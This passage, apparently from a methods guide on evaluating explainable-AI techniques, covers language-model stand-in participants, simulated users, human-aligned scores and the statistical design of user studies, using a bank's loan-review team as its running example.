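A bank that can't afford to build a humanlike simulated user can use a language model as a stand-in participant. The model reads the study's instructions, cases and explanations and answers the questions in a participant's place. Unlike the simulated users in SimEvals, it needs no training on the right answers, and it can give ratings as well as make decisions. Researchers have also built scores that predict human ratings or performance directly. Both approaches are cheap, but a team can rely on them only if their results have matched those of real people in earlier studies.

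### Prompting a language model to act as a participant

*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study with seven language models in place of the human participants. In the original study, an app predicted either whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, which was the familiar topic, or whether a chemical was safe, which was the unfamiliar one. Its explanations were either causal or counterfactual. Participants rated how helpful 16 explanations were, predicted the app's output for 16 new cases without explanations, and said how confident they were in their predictions.

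The prompts were short. In the rating task, the language model saw a case, the app's prediction and an explanation, and responded to the statement "This explanation was helpful" with one of five answers from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree". In the prediction task, it saw only the case and chose between two outputs.

People learn from the cases they have already seen, so the researchers tried two set-ups. In one, the model's earlier questions and answers stayed in the prompt. In the other, each question came separately, and the prompts for the prediction task included the 16 earlier cases as worked examples. Models that kept their earlier answers tended to agree better with people, though the level of agreement varied more between tests. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, the researchers also averaged several runs, which improved agreement in 11 of 14 comparisons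 and made no difference in the other three.

The researchers compared nine statistical results: the effects of topic, explanation type and their combination on each of the three measures. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, reproduced six. All seven models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Six out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because coin tosses would match at least six results about 25% of the time, and these were the best two of seven models. A match also depended on which average was higher, so the probability of matching six by chance was probably somewhat lower.

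*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used stand-in participants for forward simulation to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a text classifier's reasons through broader ideas instead of single words. The stand-in first reads a description of the task and the concepts that most influence the classifier's outputs. It then studies examples with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind each one, and predicts the outputs for new texts without any explanations. Control runs leave out the explanations altogether.

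Accuracy is comparable only between methods tested on the same dataset and classifier with the same settings. Poché and colleagues therefore rank the methods separately for each combination of dataset, classifier and settings, and count each ranking as one vote. One method beats another if it wins at least half of their comparisons, with ties counting as half a win, and the final ranking depends on how many other methods each one beats. This prevents a few easy datasets from dominating the result.

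Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 combinations with GPT-4o mini for about $7, roughly a hundredth of what Baer and colleagues paid 200 people. Different language models ranked the methods consistently, but that doesn't show that people would rank them the same way. For evidence of that, Poché and colleagues rely on earlier work such as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues' study. They say that language models don't replace human studies but can help researchers decide which ones are worth running.

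### Five human studies repeated with 14 models

In a much larger test, Kenny and colleagues adapted one human study for each of their five purposes of explanation and gave each study to 14 language models. In the reliance study, they told the model to pretend to be a participant with some knowledge of machine learning. They listed five people with their income brackets, then described another person and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000. They gave the model no help in one condition, and in the others they added an AI's prediction with either LIME attributions or two similar cases. The model had to reason step by step before answering.

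For most of the studies, Kenny and colleagues averaged each model's results for each condition and calculated the rank correlation with the human averages.

| Study | What the stand-in did | Conditions | Average correlation | Range over 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Rated how likely it was to see a recommended film | 6 | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 |
| Teaching | Learned a rule from examples, then predicted new cases | 3 | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
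| Reliance | Judged people's incomes, with or without AI advice | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Model improvement | Chose training data for a diabetes model | 3 | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 |
| Recourse | Rated its willingness to follow a plan for getting a loan | 200 plans | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 |

The overall average was 0.65. GPT-5 mini did best, at 0.88, and matched the human order exactly in all three studies that had three conditions. Gemma 3 27B did worst, at 0.31. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.71, below GPT-5 mini, so more capable models weren't necessarily better stand-ins. The same model could also do well on one task and badly on another. Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet reproduced the human order exactly for teaching and reliance but scored −0.50 on model improvement.

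The recourse figure measures whether the model was less willing to follow plans that required bigger changes, a pattern the human study had found in people. It doesn't compare the model's ratings with people's ratings of the same plans. The relationship in people was only moderate, so a model that scores 0.76 may be exaggerating it, and one that scores 0.50 could be closer to how people behave.

Chance probably played a large part in the model-improvement result. In the original study, 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to adjust a model's training data. The stand-ins had five attempts at a similar task. In a sample of 420 fourth attempts, only 40 improved on the best accuracy so far, and 19 of those did so by a single additional correct case out of 116.

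### When a biased stand-in still gets the order right

A stand-in can be much more accurate than people and still rank explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues write its average result with each explanation as the human average plus an error:

stand-in's average = human average + error

Subtracting the average for method 2 from the average for method 1 gives:

stand-in's gap = human gap + (error₁ − error₂)

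If people do better with method 1, the human gap is positive. The stand-in's gap is then certain to be positive too if:

|error₁ − error₂| < human gap

In the human teaching study, people answered 63.6% of questions correctly after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones. If a language model scored 20 points higher than people with both types, it would score 83.6% and 81.4%, and counterfactual explanations would still rank first. If it scored 20 points higher with counterfactual explanations but 23 points higher with causal ones, it would score 83.6% and 84.4%, and the order would reverse. This happens because the model's lead over people is 3 points larger with causal explanations, which is more than the 2.2-point gap between the human scores.

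A stand-in that meets the condition always gets the order right, but a stand-in can also get it right without meeting the condition. For example, if its errors were +23 points for counterfactuals and +20 points for causal explanations, its scores would be 86.6% and 81.4%. The order would be right, but the gap would be more than twice as large as it is for people.

Small differences in human results are therefore the hardest to reproduce. Across 26 pairs of conditions, Kenny and colleagues found that more of the 14 models got the order right when the human gap was larger (rank correlation 0.54). The loan-review team might learn from stand-ins whether similar past cases help more than feature attributions, but probably not which of its four versions of SHAP is best.

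The team also can't check the condition in advance, because it would need the human results it is trying to avoid collecting. It can only judge whether the errors are likely to be similar. A model that knows more about loans than a typical officer may have about the same advantage with every explanation. But a language model can read a table of 20 attributions without getting tired, so its advantage over an officer may be larger with the table than with a short sentence.

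### How much the correlations prove

Three conditions can be ranked in six orders. One matches the human order and gives a correlation of 1, two give 0.5, two give −0.5, and the reverse gives −1. A stand-in that ranked conditions at random would therefore get a positive correlation half the time and a perfect one a sixth of the time.

The three studies with three conditions produced 42 correlations, one for each combination of model and study. Of these, 39 were positive and 18 were perfect, while random ranking would give about 21 and 7. The 14 models learned from much of the same text and answered the same questions, so their results are not independent. If they were, the evidence would be overwhelming. If all 14 behaved like a single model, there would be only three results, all positive, which random ranking produces one time in eight. The actual strength of the evidence is somewhere between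 these two cases.

GPT-5 mini's three perfect orders also call for some caution. A single random ranker would have a 1 in 216 chance of getting all three right, but the chance that at least one of 14 random rankers would do so is about 6%.

The engagement study's result is harder to match by chance, since a random ordering of the six conditions reaches a correlation of 0.77 only about one time in 20. However, five of the six average human ratings lay between 4.93 and 5.25 on a seven-point scale, and the sixth was 3.94. A model that ranked the lowest-rated explanation last and ordered the rest at random would reach an average correlation of about 0.43.

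Kenny and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling the language models' answers while treating the human ranking as exact, so the intervals measure how stable a model's ranking is but not how uncertain the human results are. For example, Gemma 3 27B's interval for engagement runs from 0.67 to 0.67. In a human study with the same statistical power as Baer and colleagues' experiment, a true gap of 2.2 points would appear reversed about a quarter of the time. A model that gave the correct order could then score poorly.

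The stand-ins didn't do quite the same tasks as the people either. The human teaching study was about blood alcohol, but the standard formula is probably in language models' training data, so Kenny and colleagues replaced the formula with an invented rule. They used only six of the 21 explanations from the film study because the original materials were lost. In the reliance study, the control condition had no AI prediction, so a comparison with it measures the combined effect of the prediction and the explanation.

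A language model may also be too good at the task for explanations to help it much. In a second part of the reliance study, participants worked out people's professions from short biographies. The language models were already so accurate without explanations that there was little room for improvement, and Kenny and colleagues left this part out of their main analysis. Stronger models will probably reach the same limit on more tasks. A team can check for this with little effort by running the no-explanation control first.

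A model may also reproduce published results from its training data. To check for this, Kenny and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o what ratings people had given each explanation in the film study. Its average answers correlated at only 0.21 with the participants' ratings. This is reassuring, but they tested only one model on one study.

Running a language model 100 times is also different from recruiting 100 people. The variation in human answers has two parts:

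total variation = average variation within each person + variation between people

Repeating one prompt shows how much a single model's answers vary, but it doesn't reproduce differences in knowledge or attention between people. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, some people worked out how to use the heatmap and many didn't, whereas a hundred runs of one model might all succeed or all fail. More runs make the model's own ranking more stable. On average, 100 runs recovered 93.4% of the pairwise orders in each model's full results, and 300 runs recovered 96.7%, but neither figure measures agreement with people.

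### Simulated customers in tests of AI agents

Developers of AI agents for customer service often test them with language models that play the customer. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with real people on online shopping tasks, such as returning an order, using GPT-4o as the agent throughout.

The choice of simulated customer made a difference. On 115 tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. The researchers then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, gave them to real people, and measured the mismatch:

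calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated customers|

The sum runs over the difficulty levels, and wᵢ is the share of human attempts at level i. For people in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. On tasks that the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of real customers. On tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation, it succeeded with 39.0% of real customers.

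Some of this mismatch may arise because the researchers sorted tasks by difficulty using only five simulated runs of each. An agent that completes a task 15% of the time would fail all five runs 44% of the time, making the task look impossible. That problem can't explain why the error was 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English, because both groups did tasks from the same set. A bank that tested its loan explanations on stand-ins for applicants could similarly misjudge how well the explanations work for some of its customers.

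Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users are unreliable, but they checked whether success rates matched those of real people, while Kenny and colleagues, who found simulated users useful, checked whether rankings matched. Real people used only one agent in Seshadri and colleagues' shopping study, so it can't show whether simulated customers would have ranked several agents correctly.

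It does show that a simulated user's errors can vary a lot from one situation to another. On the two groups of tasks above, the simulated success rates were 30.8 points too low and 21 points too high, although the human success rates differed by only 8.2 points. The errors happened to widen the gap, so the simulation still ranked the two groups correctly. But a 60-point lead in simulation corresponded to an 8-point lead with people, so a team shouldn't use the size of a simulated difference to estimate how much people would benefit.

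### A score trained on human ratings

A team can also train a model on ratings that people have already given. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) did this for explanations of image classifiers and called the result PASTA. They applied 20 explanation methods to 1,000 images. Some methods produced heatmaps, and others listed concepts, such as "wheel" or "headlight" for a car. For each of roughly 21,100 explanations, five people answered six questions, which gave 633,000 ratings.

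To predict a rating, the system overlays the heatmap on the image or puts the concepts into a sentence. A vision-language model, which can process pictures and text, converts the result into a list of numbers. A small network then predicts the most common of the five human ratings from these numbers. Heatmaps and concept lists therefore get scores on the same scale, which deletion tests can't provide.

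The researchers tested the score on images and methods that were not in its training data. The table gives rank correlations for one of the best versions. The last column shows how well a single rater agreed with the most common rating.

| Question | PASTA score | Single rater |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the label? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Can I trust it? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
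| Could most people understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a large change to the image? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The last column somewhat overstates how accurate a single rater is, because each rater's own answer helps decide which rating is most common. Even allowing for this, the score is far less accurate than a single rater. A correlation of 0.5 might help find explanations that people would strongly dislike, but a correlation of 0.2 is of little use.

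These correlations pool many images and methods, so they don't show how well PASTA would rank new methods by their average rating. Some of the methods held back for testing were also not very new, since several of the heatmap methods are variants of Grad-CAM. A completely different kind of explanation would be a harder test.

The ratings came from only 24 people, all living in India and aged 19 to 37, according to Kazmierczak and colleagues' 2024 preprint. The preprint also reports only a weak correlation between their ratings and a computed faithfulness score. This is unsurprising, because raters can see whether a heatmap covers a dog but not whether the classifier used the dog to make its prediction.

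This becomes a problem if developers start to optimise for the score. Kazmierczak and colleagues tried it with RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image to find the areas that matter to the classifier. They changed how RISE weighs each random mask:

weight = λ × PASTA score + (1 − λ) × classifier's score for the label

In one example, raising λ from 0 (ordinary RISE) to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap began to highlight areas that didn't matter and miss others that did. A team that uses PASTA should therefore keep a separate faithfulness test and be suspicious of any method tuned to predicted ratings.

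### A score checked against human performance

*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents the Machine Interpretability Score, which predicts how well people perform a task instead of what they say they like. The score applies to single units of an image network, such as one neuron. The explanation of a unit is a set of pictures that activate it strongly and a set that activate it weakly. A person studies both sets, then picks which of two new pictures activates the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

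The score replaces the person with software that estimates how similar two pictures look to people. If picture A is the right answer and picture B the wrong one, the predicted chance of choosing correctly is:

p = σ(α × [(A's similarity to the strong set − A's similarity to the weak set) − (B's similarity to the strong set − B's similarity to the weak set)])

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability, and α controls how quickly p moves away from 0.5. Suppose A's similarities are 0.7 and 0.3, and B's are 0.4 and 0.5. The term in square brackets is then 0.4 − (−0.1) = 0.5. If α is 6, p is σ(3), or about 0.95. The final score is the average of p over 20 pairs of pictures.

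The human data for the first check came from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which released more than 130,000 answers. Across 767 units, the score correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that a perfect score would reach only about 0.82, because roughly 30 people judged each unit and their results vary somewhat by chance. When the researchers averaged over units to compare whole networks, the rank correlation was 0.94.

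They then made predictions before collecting new human data. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation was 0.85, partly because choosing extreme units makes a strong correlation easier to get. The correct prediction of the order is still better evidence than any of the results for PASTA or the stand-in participants.

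The score probably works so well because the human task is mostly comparing pictures by eye, and its similarity software was trained on human judgements of how similar pictures look. No similarity measure covers a task like a loan officer's, which involves weighing an applicant's income against their debts and deciding whether the model has missed something. The main comparisons also varied the unit or the network while keeping the kind of explanation fixed, so they show that the score can find units that people understand, but not that it could choose between LIME and SHAP.

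### Predicting ratings and predicting usefulness

A substitute for participants can be no more relevant than the human result it predicts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of models, defines usefulness as how much an explanation improves people's predictions of a model's output or their success in repairing its errors, and neither measure includes ratings.

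PASTA predicts ratings. So do the language models that replace participants in Kenny and colleagues' engagement and recourse studies, where the models are asked what they would watch or do. Kenny and colleagues' other three studies measure performance. The Machine Interpretability Score predicts people's accuracy with an explanation but doesn't subtract their accuracy without one, so a unit could score highly because its behaviour is easy to guess even without the explanation.

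Even a model that predicted people's preferences perfectly could choose the wrong explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, most people who made their own judgements preferred the explanation that left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

The loan-review team wants to increase the share of correct decisions, so it should test how explanations affect a language model's decisions rather than ask the model which explanation a loan officer would find most helpful. The team should give the language model past applications, have it approve or refuse each one, and compare its decisions with what the borrowers went on to do. The control should include the credit model's score but no explanation. If the language model is right 78% of the time in the control, 82% with similar past cases and 79% with SHAP, the estimated gains are 4 points for similar cases and 1 point for SHAP. The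 3-point difference is a reason to include similar past cases in the user study, but officers who know the local economy and have five minutes per case may not show the same difference.

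## Setting the shortlist and running the user study

The loan-review team now has several low-effort ways to drop candidates before it asks any loan officers to take part. It has to decide what order to use them in and how many of its 12 methods to keep.

### Five stages and what each may remove

The cheapest and most clear-cut tests should come first, because every method they remove saves work later.

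| Stage | What it may remove | What it should leave in |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Methods that are too slow, don't fit the model or break the law | Everything the team could actually use |
| Failure tests | Methods that do no better than random numbers, or that ignore the model | Methods that score slightly below the others |
| Simulated users | Methods that give a significantly smaller gain than the others | Methods that trail by less than the margin of error |
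| Pilot | Displays that people misread or ignore | Methods with low accuracy in the pilot |
| Full study | Methods that don't beat the control | Any method that does |

The team has already used its constraints to cut the list from 20 configurations to 12. It runs failure tests next because a study of unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect, as Rong and colleagues point out. They found that most user studies don't check whether the explanations are faithful.

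A pilot is too small to compare methods. With five people per arm and a typical spread in accuracy, the difference between two arms has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so a method may do badly just by chance. A pilot is useful for fixing the display, the instructions and the timing. *Explanation Navigator*, for instance, used one to estimate that its study would take 15 minutes.

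### What a screen does to the odds

Suppose that three of the 12 candidates would help loan officers and nine would not, though the team doesn't know which. A screen keeps 80% of useful methods and 50% of useless ones. On average:

useful methods kept = 3 × 0.8 = 2.4

useless methods kept = 9 × 0.5 = 4.5

useful share = 2.4 / (2.4 + 4.5) = 35%

About seven methods remain, and 35% of them are useful instead of 25%. An uninformative screen keeps useful and useless methods at the same rate. At a 50% rate, it leaves 1.5 useful methods and 4.5 useless ones, so the useful share is still 25%. Both screens shorten the list, so the team can't tell from its length whether the screen was informative.

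Adding a second screen that is equally accurate, and whose errors are independent of the first's, would leave about four methods, 46% of them useful, but it would lower the best method's chance of passing both screens to 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Failure tests followed by simulated users would be a better pair than two deletion scores, whose errors probably overlap. The failure tests check how the explanation relates to the model, and the simulated users check whether it contains information for the task.

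### How many methods 650 people can test

Suppose the team can recruit 650 people. The smallest gain over the control that a study can reliably detect is:

detectable gain = (z₁ + z₂) × SD × √(2/n)

Here n is the number of people per arm and SD is the standard deviation of their accuracy. A stricter significance test raises z₁, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size. Baer and colleagues assumed an SD of 17.3 percentage points. With 50 people per arm and a single one-sided test at the 5% level (z₁ = 1.64), the formula gives the 8.6 points they reported.

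A study with 12 methods makes 12 comparisons with the control, and each could produce a false alarm. If the tests were independent and no method worked, at least one would look significant 46% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons. It is slightly too strict here, because arms that share a control tend to give false alarms together, but it is simple. For 12 methods it raises z₁ to 2.64, and for three methods to 2.13. Splitting 650 people over 13 arms or over four gives:

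12 methods: (2.64 + 0.84) × 17.3 × √(2/50) = 12.0 points

3 methods: (2.13 + 0.84) × 17.3 × √(2/162) = 5.7 points

The smaller study is twice as sensitive, but three methods picked at random include the best one only a quarter of the time. The next table combines the two risks, assuming the best method raises accuracy by 8 points.

| Methods tested | People per arm | Detectable gain (points) | Best method included | Gain detected if included | Overall chance |
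|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 50 | 12.0 | 100% | 37% | 37% |
| 7 left by one screen | 81 | 8.9 | 80% | 69% | 55% |
| 4 left by two screens | 130 | 6.6 | 64% | 93% | 60% |
| 3 picked at random | 162 | 5.7 | 25% | 98% | 24% |

Testing seven methods picked at random would give an overall chance of 40%, hardly better than testing all 12, so nearly all the benefit of screening to seven comes from the screen's accuracy, not from the shorter list.

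A team that expects explanations to help a lot should screen lightly or not at all. If the best method raised accuracy by 12 points instead of 8, the team would find it 80% of the time by testing all 12 methods, compared with 78% after one screen and 64% after two.

These figures depend on the assumed standard deviation. In Baer and colleagues' results, it ranged from 12.5 to 23.7 points and was largest with fully correct heatmaps, which some people learned to use and others didn't. With a standard deviation of 23.7 points, the smallest gain the study of three methods could detect would be 7.8 points, and the team would need almost twice as many people to bring that back down to 5.7.

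Making the control arm larger than the others helps the team a little, because each method is compared with it. Bennett and Mander (2020), in *Designs for adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, note that the best allocation in a standard trial with several treatments has a larger control arm. A common rule sets its size by multiplying the size of a treatment arm by the square root of the number of treatments. With seven methods, that means about 181 people in the control arm and 67 in each other arm. This lowers the smallest detectable gain from 8.9 to 8.1 points, but makes comparisons between two explanation methods less precise.

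### Including a method that scored badly

If the team tests only the methods that its screen favoured, it will never find out whether the screen works. It should therefore add one method drawn at random from those that met the constraints but were rejected by the screen. A method that failed the constraints couldn't be used anyway, and picking the worst one would make the test of the screen too easy to pass.

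Including a single low scorer in the user study gives only weak evidence about whether the screen works. The screen that keeps 80% of useful methods and 50% of useless ones rejects 0.6 useful methods and 4.5 useless ones on average, so about 12% of its rejects are useful. For an uninformative screen, the share is 25%. If the low scorer turns out to help people, the odds that the screen is uninformative roughly double. If it doesn't help, the odds that the screen is informative rise by less than a fifth. The team still learns more than it would without the low scorer, and the evidence adds up if other teams also include one.

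The extra arm weakens the study only slightly. Adding a randomly drawn low scorer to the four methods that passed both screens leaves 108 people per arm and raises the smallest detectable gain from 6.6 to 7.5 points. The chance of finding the best method among the original four falls from 60% to 55%. But the screens may have rejected the best method, and the random draw will sometimes pick it, which brings the overall chance back to about 59%.

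### Dropping arms midway

The team can narrow its shortlist during the user study. Clinical trials often start with several treatments and drop the weaker ones along the way. *A multi-stage drop-the-losers design for multi-arm clinical trials* (Wason, Stallard and colleagues, 2016) describes a version that drops a set number of treatments at planned points. In a 4:2:1 design, four treatments start, the best two continue after the first check, and one continues after the second. The control stays throughout. The total number of participants is fixed in advance, which makes the study easier to budget for.

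In one example, a trial of four treatments needs 420 patients without any interim checks, and a single check reduces that by 14% if results arrive immediately. If each result takes 24 weeks and four patients join every week, the check doesn't reduce the number of patients, because most have already joined by the time the early results come in. A study of past loans avoids this delay because the bank already knows who repaid and can mark an officer's decision immediately.

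Dropping methods partway through the study changes the error rates, so the final significance test has to account for the surviving method having been picked as the best of several. Wason and colleagues warn that keeping more methods than planned raises the chance of a false positive, while dropping more than planned lowers it. The surviving method's estimated benefit also tends to be too high. Suppose two methods each truly raise accuracy by 5 points, but the first half of the study happens to show gains of 3 and 7. If the team keeps the second method, its final average will tend to be above 5 because it includes the first-half result.

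The team also has to decide which error rate to control. *Type I error rates of multi-arm multi-stage clinical trials* (Bratton, Parmar and colleagues, 2016) defines the pairwise rate as the chance of recommending one particular treatment that doesn't work, and the familywise rate as the chance of recommending at least one such treatment. The Bonferroni correction controls the familywise rate.

Statisticians disagree about when it is necessary to control the familywise error rate. In *A Multi‐Stage Drop‐the‐Loser Design With Superiority Boundaries*, Greenstreet, Khan and colleagues (2026) control only the pairwise rate because their trial evaluates distinct drugs. Their design also lets the whole trial stop early if every remaining drug has beaten the control. The loan-review team will install only one method, and its candidates include several versions of SHAP, so the familywise rate suits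 the team better.

### Adding an arm midway

A promising new explanation method might appear halfway through the study. Lee, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials*, explain that the main danger in adding an arm partway through is change over time. Suppose officers in the control arm get 70% of decisions right in the first half of the study and 74% in the second, perhaps because word has spread about how the model behaves. A new method that is no better than the control and joins for the second half would score 74%. It would seem to add 2 points if compared with the control's overall average of 72%.

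The usual solution is to compare the new method only with control participants who joined after the team added it. This loses some precision because it ignores half the control arm. The extra comparison also raises the familywise error rate. Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020) show how to calculate that rate in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials*. If the team suspects from the start that it may add a method, it can divide the 5% by five instead of four.

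### The fraud study and its more realistic repeat

Two studies of the same fraud analysts show how much a user study's design can affect its result. In the first, Jesus and colleagues used three stages to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the model's score. The three analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the payment data, then 200 more with the model's score, and then 300 for each explanation method. Every explanation listed six features in the same format so that the analysts couldn't identify the method by its look. The payments all had middling scores, as they would in the analysts' normal work, but the researchers chose them so that half were fraudulent.

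The researchers used the first two stages to plan the third and calculated that 300 payments per method would be enough to detect a 15-point difference. The gains over the score alone were only 5.5 to 8.7 points, too small for the study to confirm.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study with the same three analysts, giving each of them only unfamiliar payments from the same pool. It kept the real fraud rate of 15%, used 500 payments in every arm, and let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. It also added two arms with fake explanations, one listing features at random and the other listing irrelevant details such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

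| Analysts saw | Possible revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% |
| Data and model score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% |
| TreeSHAP added | 9.7% | 67 | 38% |
| TreeInterpreter added | 10.0% | 66 | 41% |
| LIME added | 11.6% | 58 | 39% |
| Random features added | 9.0% | 56 | 39% |
| Irrelevant features added | 9.7% | 62 | 30% |

The model's score made analysts much faster. No explanation method significantly reduced the loss of revenue or significantly improved accuracy, and both TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. Even so, analysts were more confident with explanations. They felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME.

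The fake explanations, which showed random features, did about as well as the real ones. Analysts noticed that something was wrong and rated their information as much poorer, but their results barely changed. A faithfulness test should rank random features last, so its scores would not have predicted revenue here. However, none of the real methods helped either, so there was no benefit for a score to predict.

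### What changed between the two studies

The fraud rate accounts for much of the difference in accuracy. An analyst who approves nearly everything is right about half the time when half the payments are fraudulent, and about 85% of the time when 15% are. The first study's published error rates make it possible to estimate what its accuracy would have been at the real fraud rate:

accuracy = 0.15 × share of fraud caught + 0.85 × share of legitimate payments approved

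With SHAP, analysts caught 31.1% of frauds and approved 88.0% of legitimate payments, which gives 79.5%.

| Analysts saw | First study | First study, adjusted to 15% fraud | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Data and model score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| SHAP added | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| TreeInterpreter added | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| LIME added | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

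After the adjustment, all three explanation methods did better than the payment data alone, although nobody's behaviour had changed. Four of the five adjusted figures are within 3 points of the corresponding figures in the second study.

The exception is the arm with the score but no explanation, where the studies differ by 10 points, more than chance would usually produce with samples of this size. The new option to escalate can't explain the gap, since analysts used it for only 2.2% of the payments in that arm. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate may have misled the analysts, but the data-only arm had the same rate, and its adjusted figure matches the second study's almost exactly.

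Whatever the cause, explanations seemed to help in the first study mainly because the control did so badly. The control had 200 payments, while each explanation method had 300. The loan-review team should make its control the largest arm.

In each study, all the analysts went through the stages in the same order, so practice and fatigue could look like effects of the explanations. In the second study, analysts saw TreeSHAP before any other explanation method and the fake explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues think that analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end, which would help explain why they were faster with random features than with TreeSHAP.

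### Choosing an outcome that matches the job

LIME had the highest accuracy in the second study and also the largest loss of revenue. Analysts who saw LIME explanations blocked fewer legitimate customers than those who saw only the score, but they missed more fraud, which costs more. Amarasinghe and colleagues valued an approved legitimate payment at four times its amount, to include the customer's future purchases. They put the cost of blocking a legitimate payment at 0.8 times its amount and the cost of missing a fraudulent one at three times its amount.

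Suppose an analyst reviews ten legitimate payments and two frauds, all for $100. Perfect decisions would be worth $4,000. An analyst who gets 11 of the 12 decisions right loses $300 of that (7.5%) if the mistake is missing a fraud, but only $80 (2%) if it is blocking a legitimate customer.

The loan-review team planned to measure the share of correct decisions, which gives equal weight to a default and a lost customer. If a default costs the bank ten times what it earns on a good loan, the team should weight the errors to reflect that. A measure in money varies more because a few large loans can dominate it, so the study will need more cases. The team should also set the weights before the study starts. Amarasinghe and colleagues set theirs after the experiment, partly by asking the analysts.

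The study cases should have the same default rate as the borderline applications officers see, even though this leaves fewer defaults to learn from. The team could include extra defaults and adjust the results afterwards, as in the table above, but officers might decide differently if they noticed that half of the applicants were failing to repay.

Ratings belong in the study as a secondary measure. Jesus and colleagues asked for ratings only after showing an explanation, so they had nothing to compare the answers with. In the repeat study, analysts answered the same questions in every arm, which let the researchers see that explanations raised confidence.

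### Loan officers or lay participants

The 650 participants in the earlier calculation would have to be lay people, since few banks could spare that many officers. Lay people can show whether a display is readable, but they may not benefit from the same explanations as experts. One study that Rong and colleagues reviewed found that explanations improved novices' performance but lowered experts' performance.

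Expert studies are usually small. Rong and colleagues cite one with 14 medical professionals and another with five radiologists, while studies that assign each participant to a single condition average about 350 people. With few experts, it makes sense for each person to work under every condition, on different cases, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. Labarta and colleagues had each of their 139 participants judge four images with every kind of explanation.

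Suppose 24 loan officers each review 40 applications in each of four arms and get about 75% right. If the benefit of an explanation varies between officers with a standard deviation of 5 points, the study could detect a gain as small as about 7 points, almost as good as the 5.7 points detectable with 650 lay participants in four arms. But at five minutes per application, each officer would need over 13 hours, and the group about 320.

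A Latin square balances the order of conditions. It splits the officers into four groups and gives each group a different order, so that every condition comes first for one group, second for another, and so on. Officers may still use what earlier explanations taught them about the model in later conditions. If that seems likely to matter, the control can come first for everyone, as in Hase and Bansal's study, with a separate group that never gets explanations to measure the effect of practice.

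With only three analysts, Amarasinghe and colleagues could not compare groups of people, so they randomly assigned payments to the study arms. Five hundred decisions by three people are little evidence of how a fourth would perform. This limit mattered less than usual because the three analysts were the company's whole team. The same would be true for a bank that tests all of its loan officers, until it hires more.

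### Writing the plan down first

Preregistration means publishing the study plan before collecting data. According to Rong and colleagues, the plan should cover the hypotheses, the measures, the number of participants and the rules for excluding people. Preregistration stops researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. *WebXAII* (2025), which presents free software for running such studies, passes on a related recommendation to define in advance what the explanation is supposed to achieve.

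The loan-review team should add the cost of each type of error, the correction for multiple comparisons, and the dates and rules for dropping any arms. It should also record the screen's ranking of every method in the study. Otherwise, if the low-scoring method does well, someone will be tempted to reinterpret its score as better than it was.

The number of participants should depend on the smallest gain worth having. The study in *Explanation Navigator* needed 53 people in each of its six groups, or 318 in total, to detect what statisticians conventionally call a medium effect, but that convention is unrelated to what a bank needs. If an explanation has to raise accuracy by 4 points to cover its cost, a study that can detect only gains of 7 points or more will probably miss an explanation that meets that requirement.

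### Showing that two methods are equivalent

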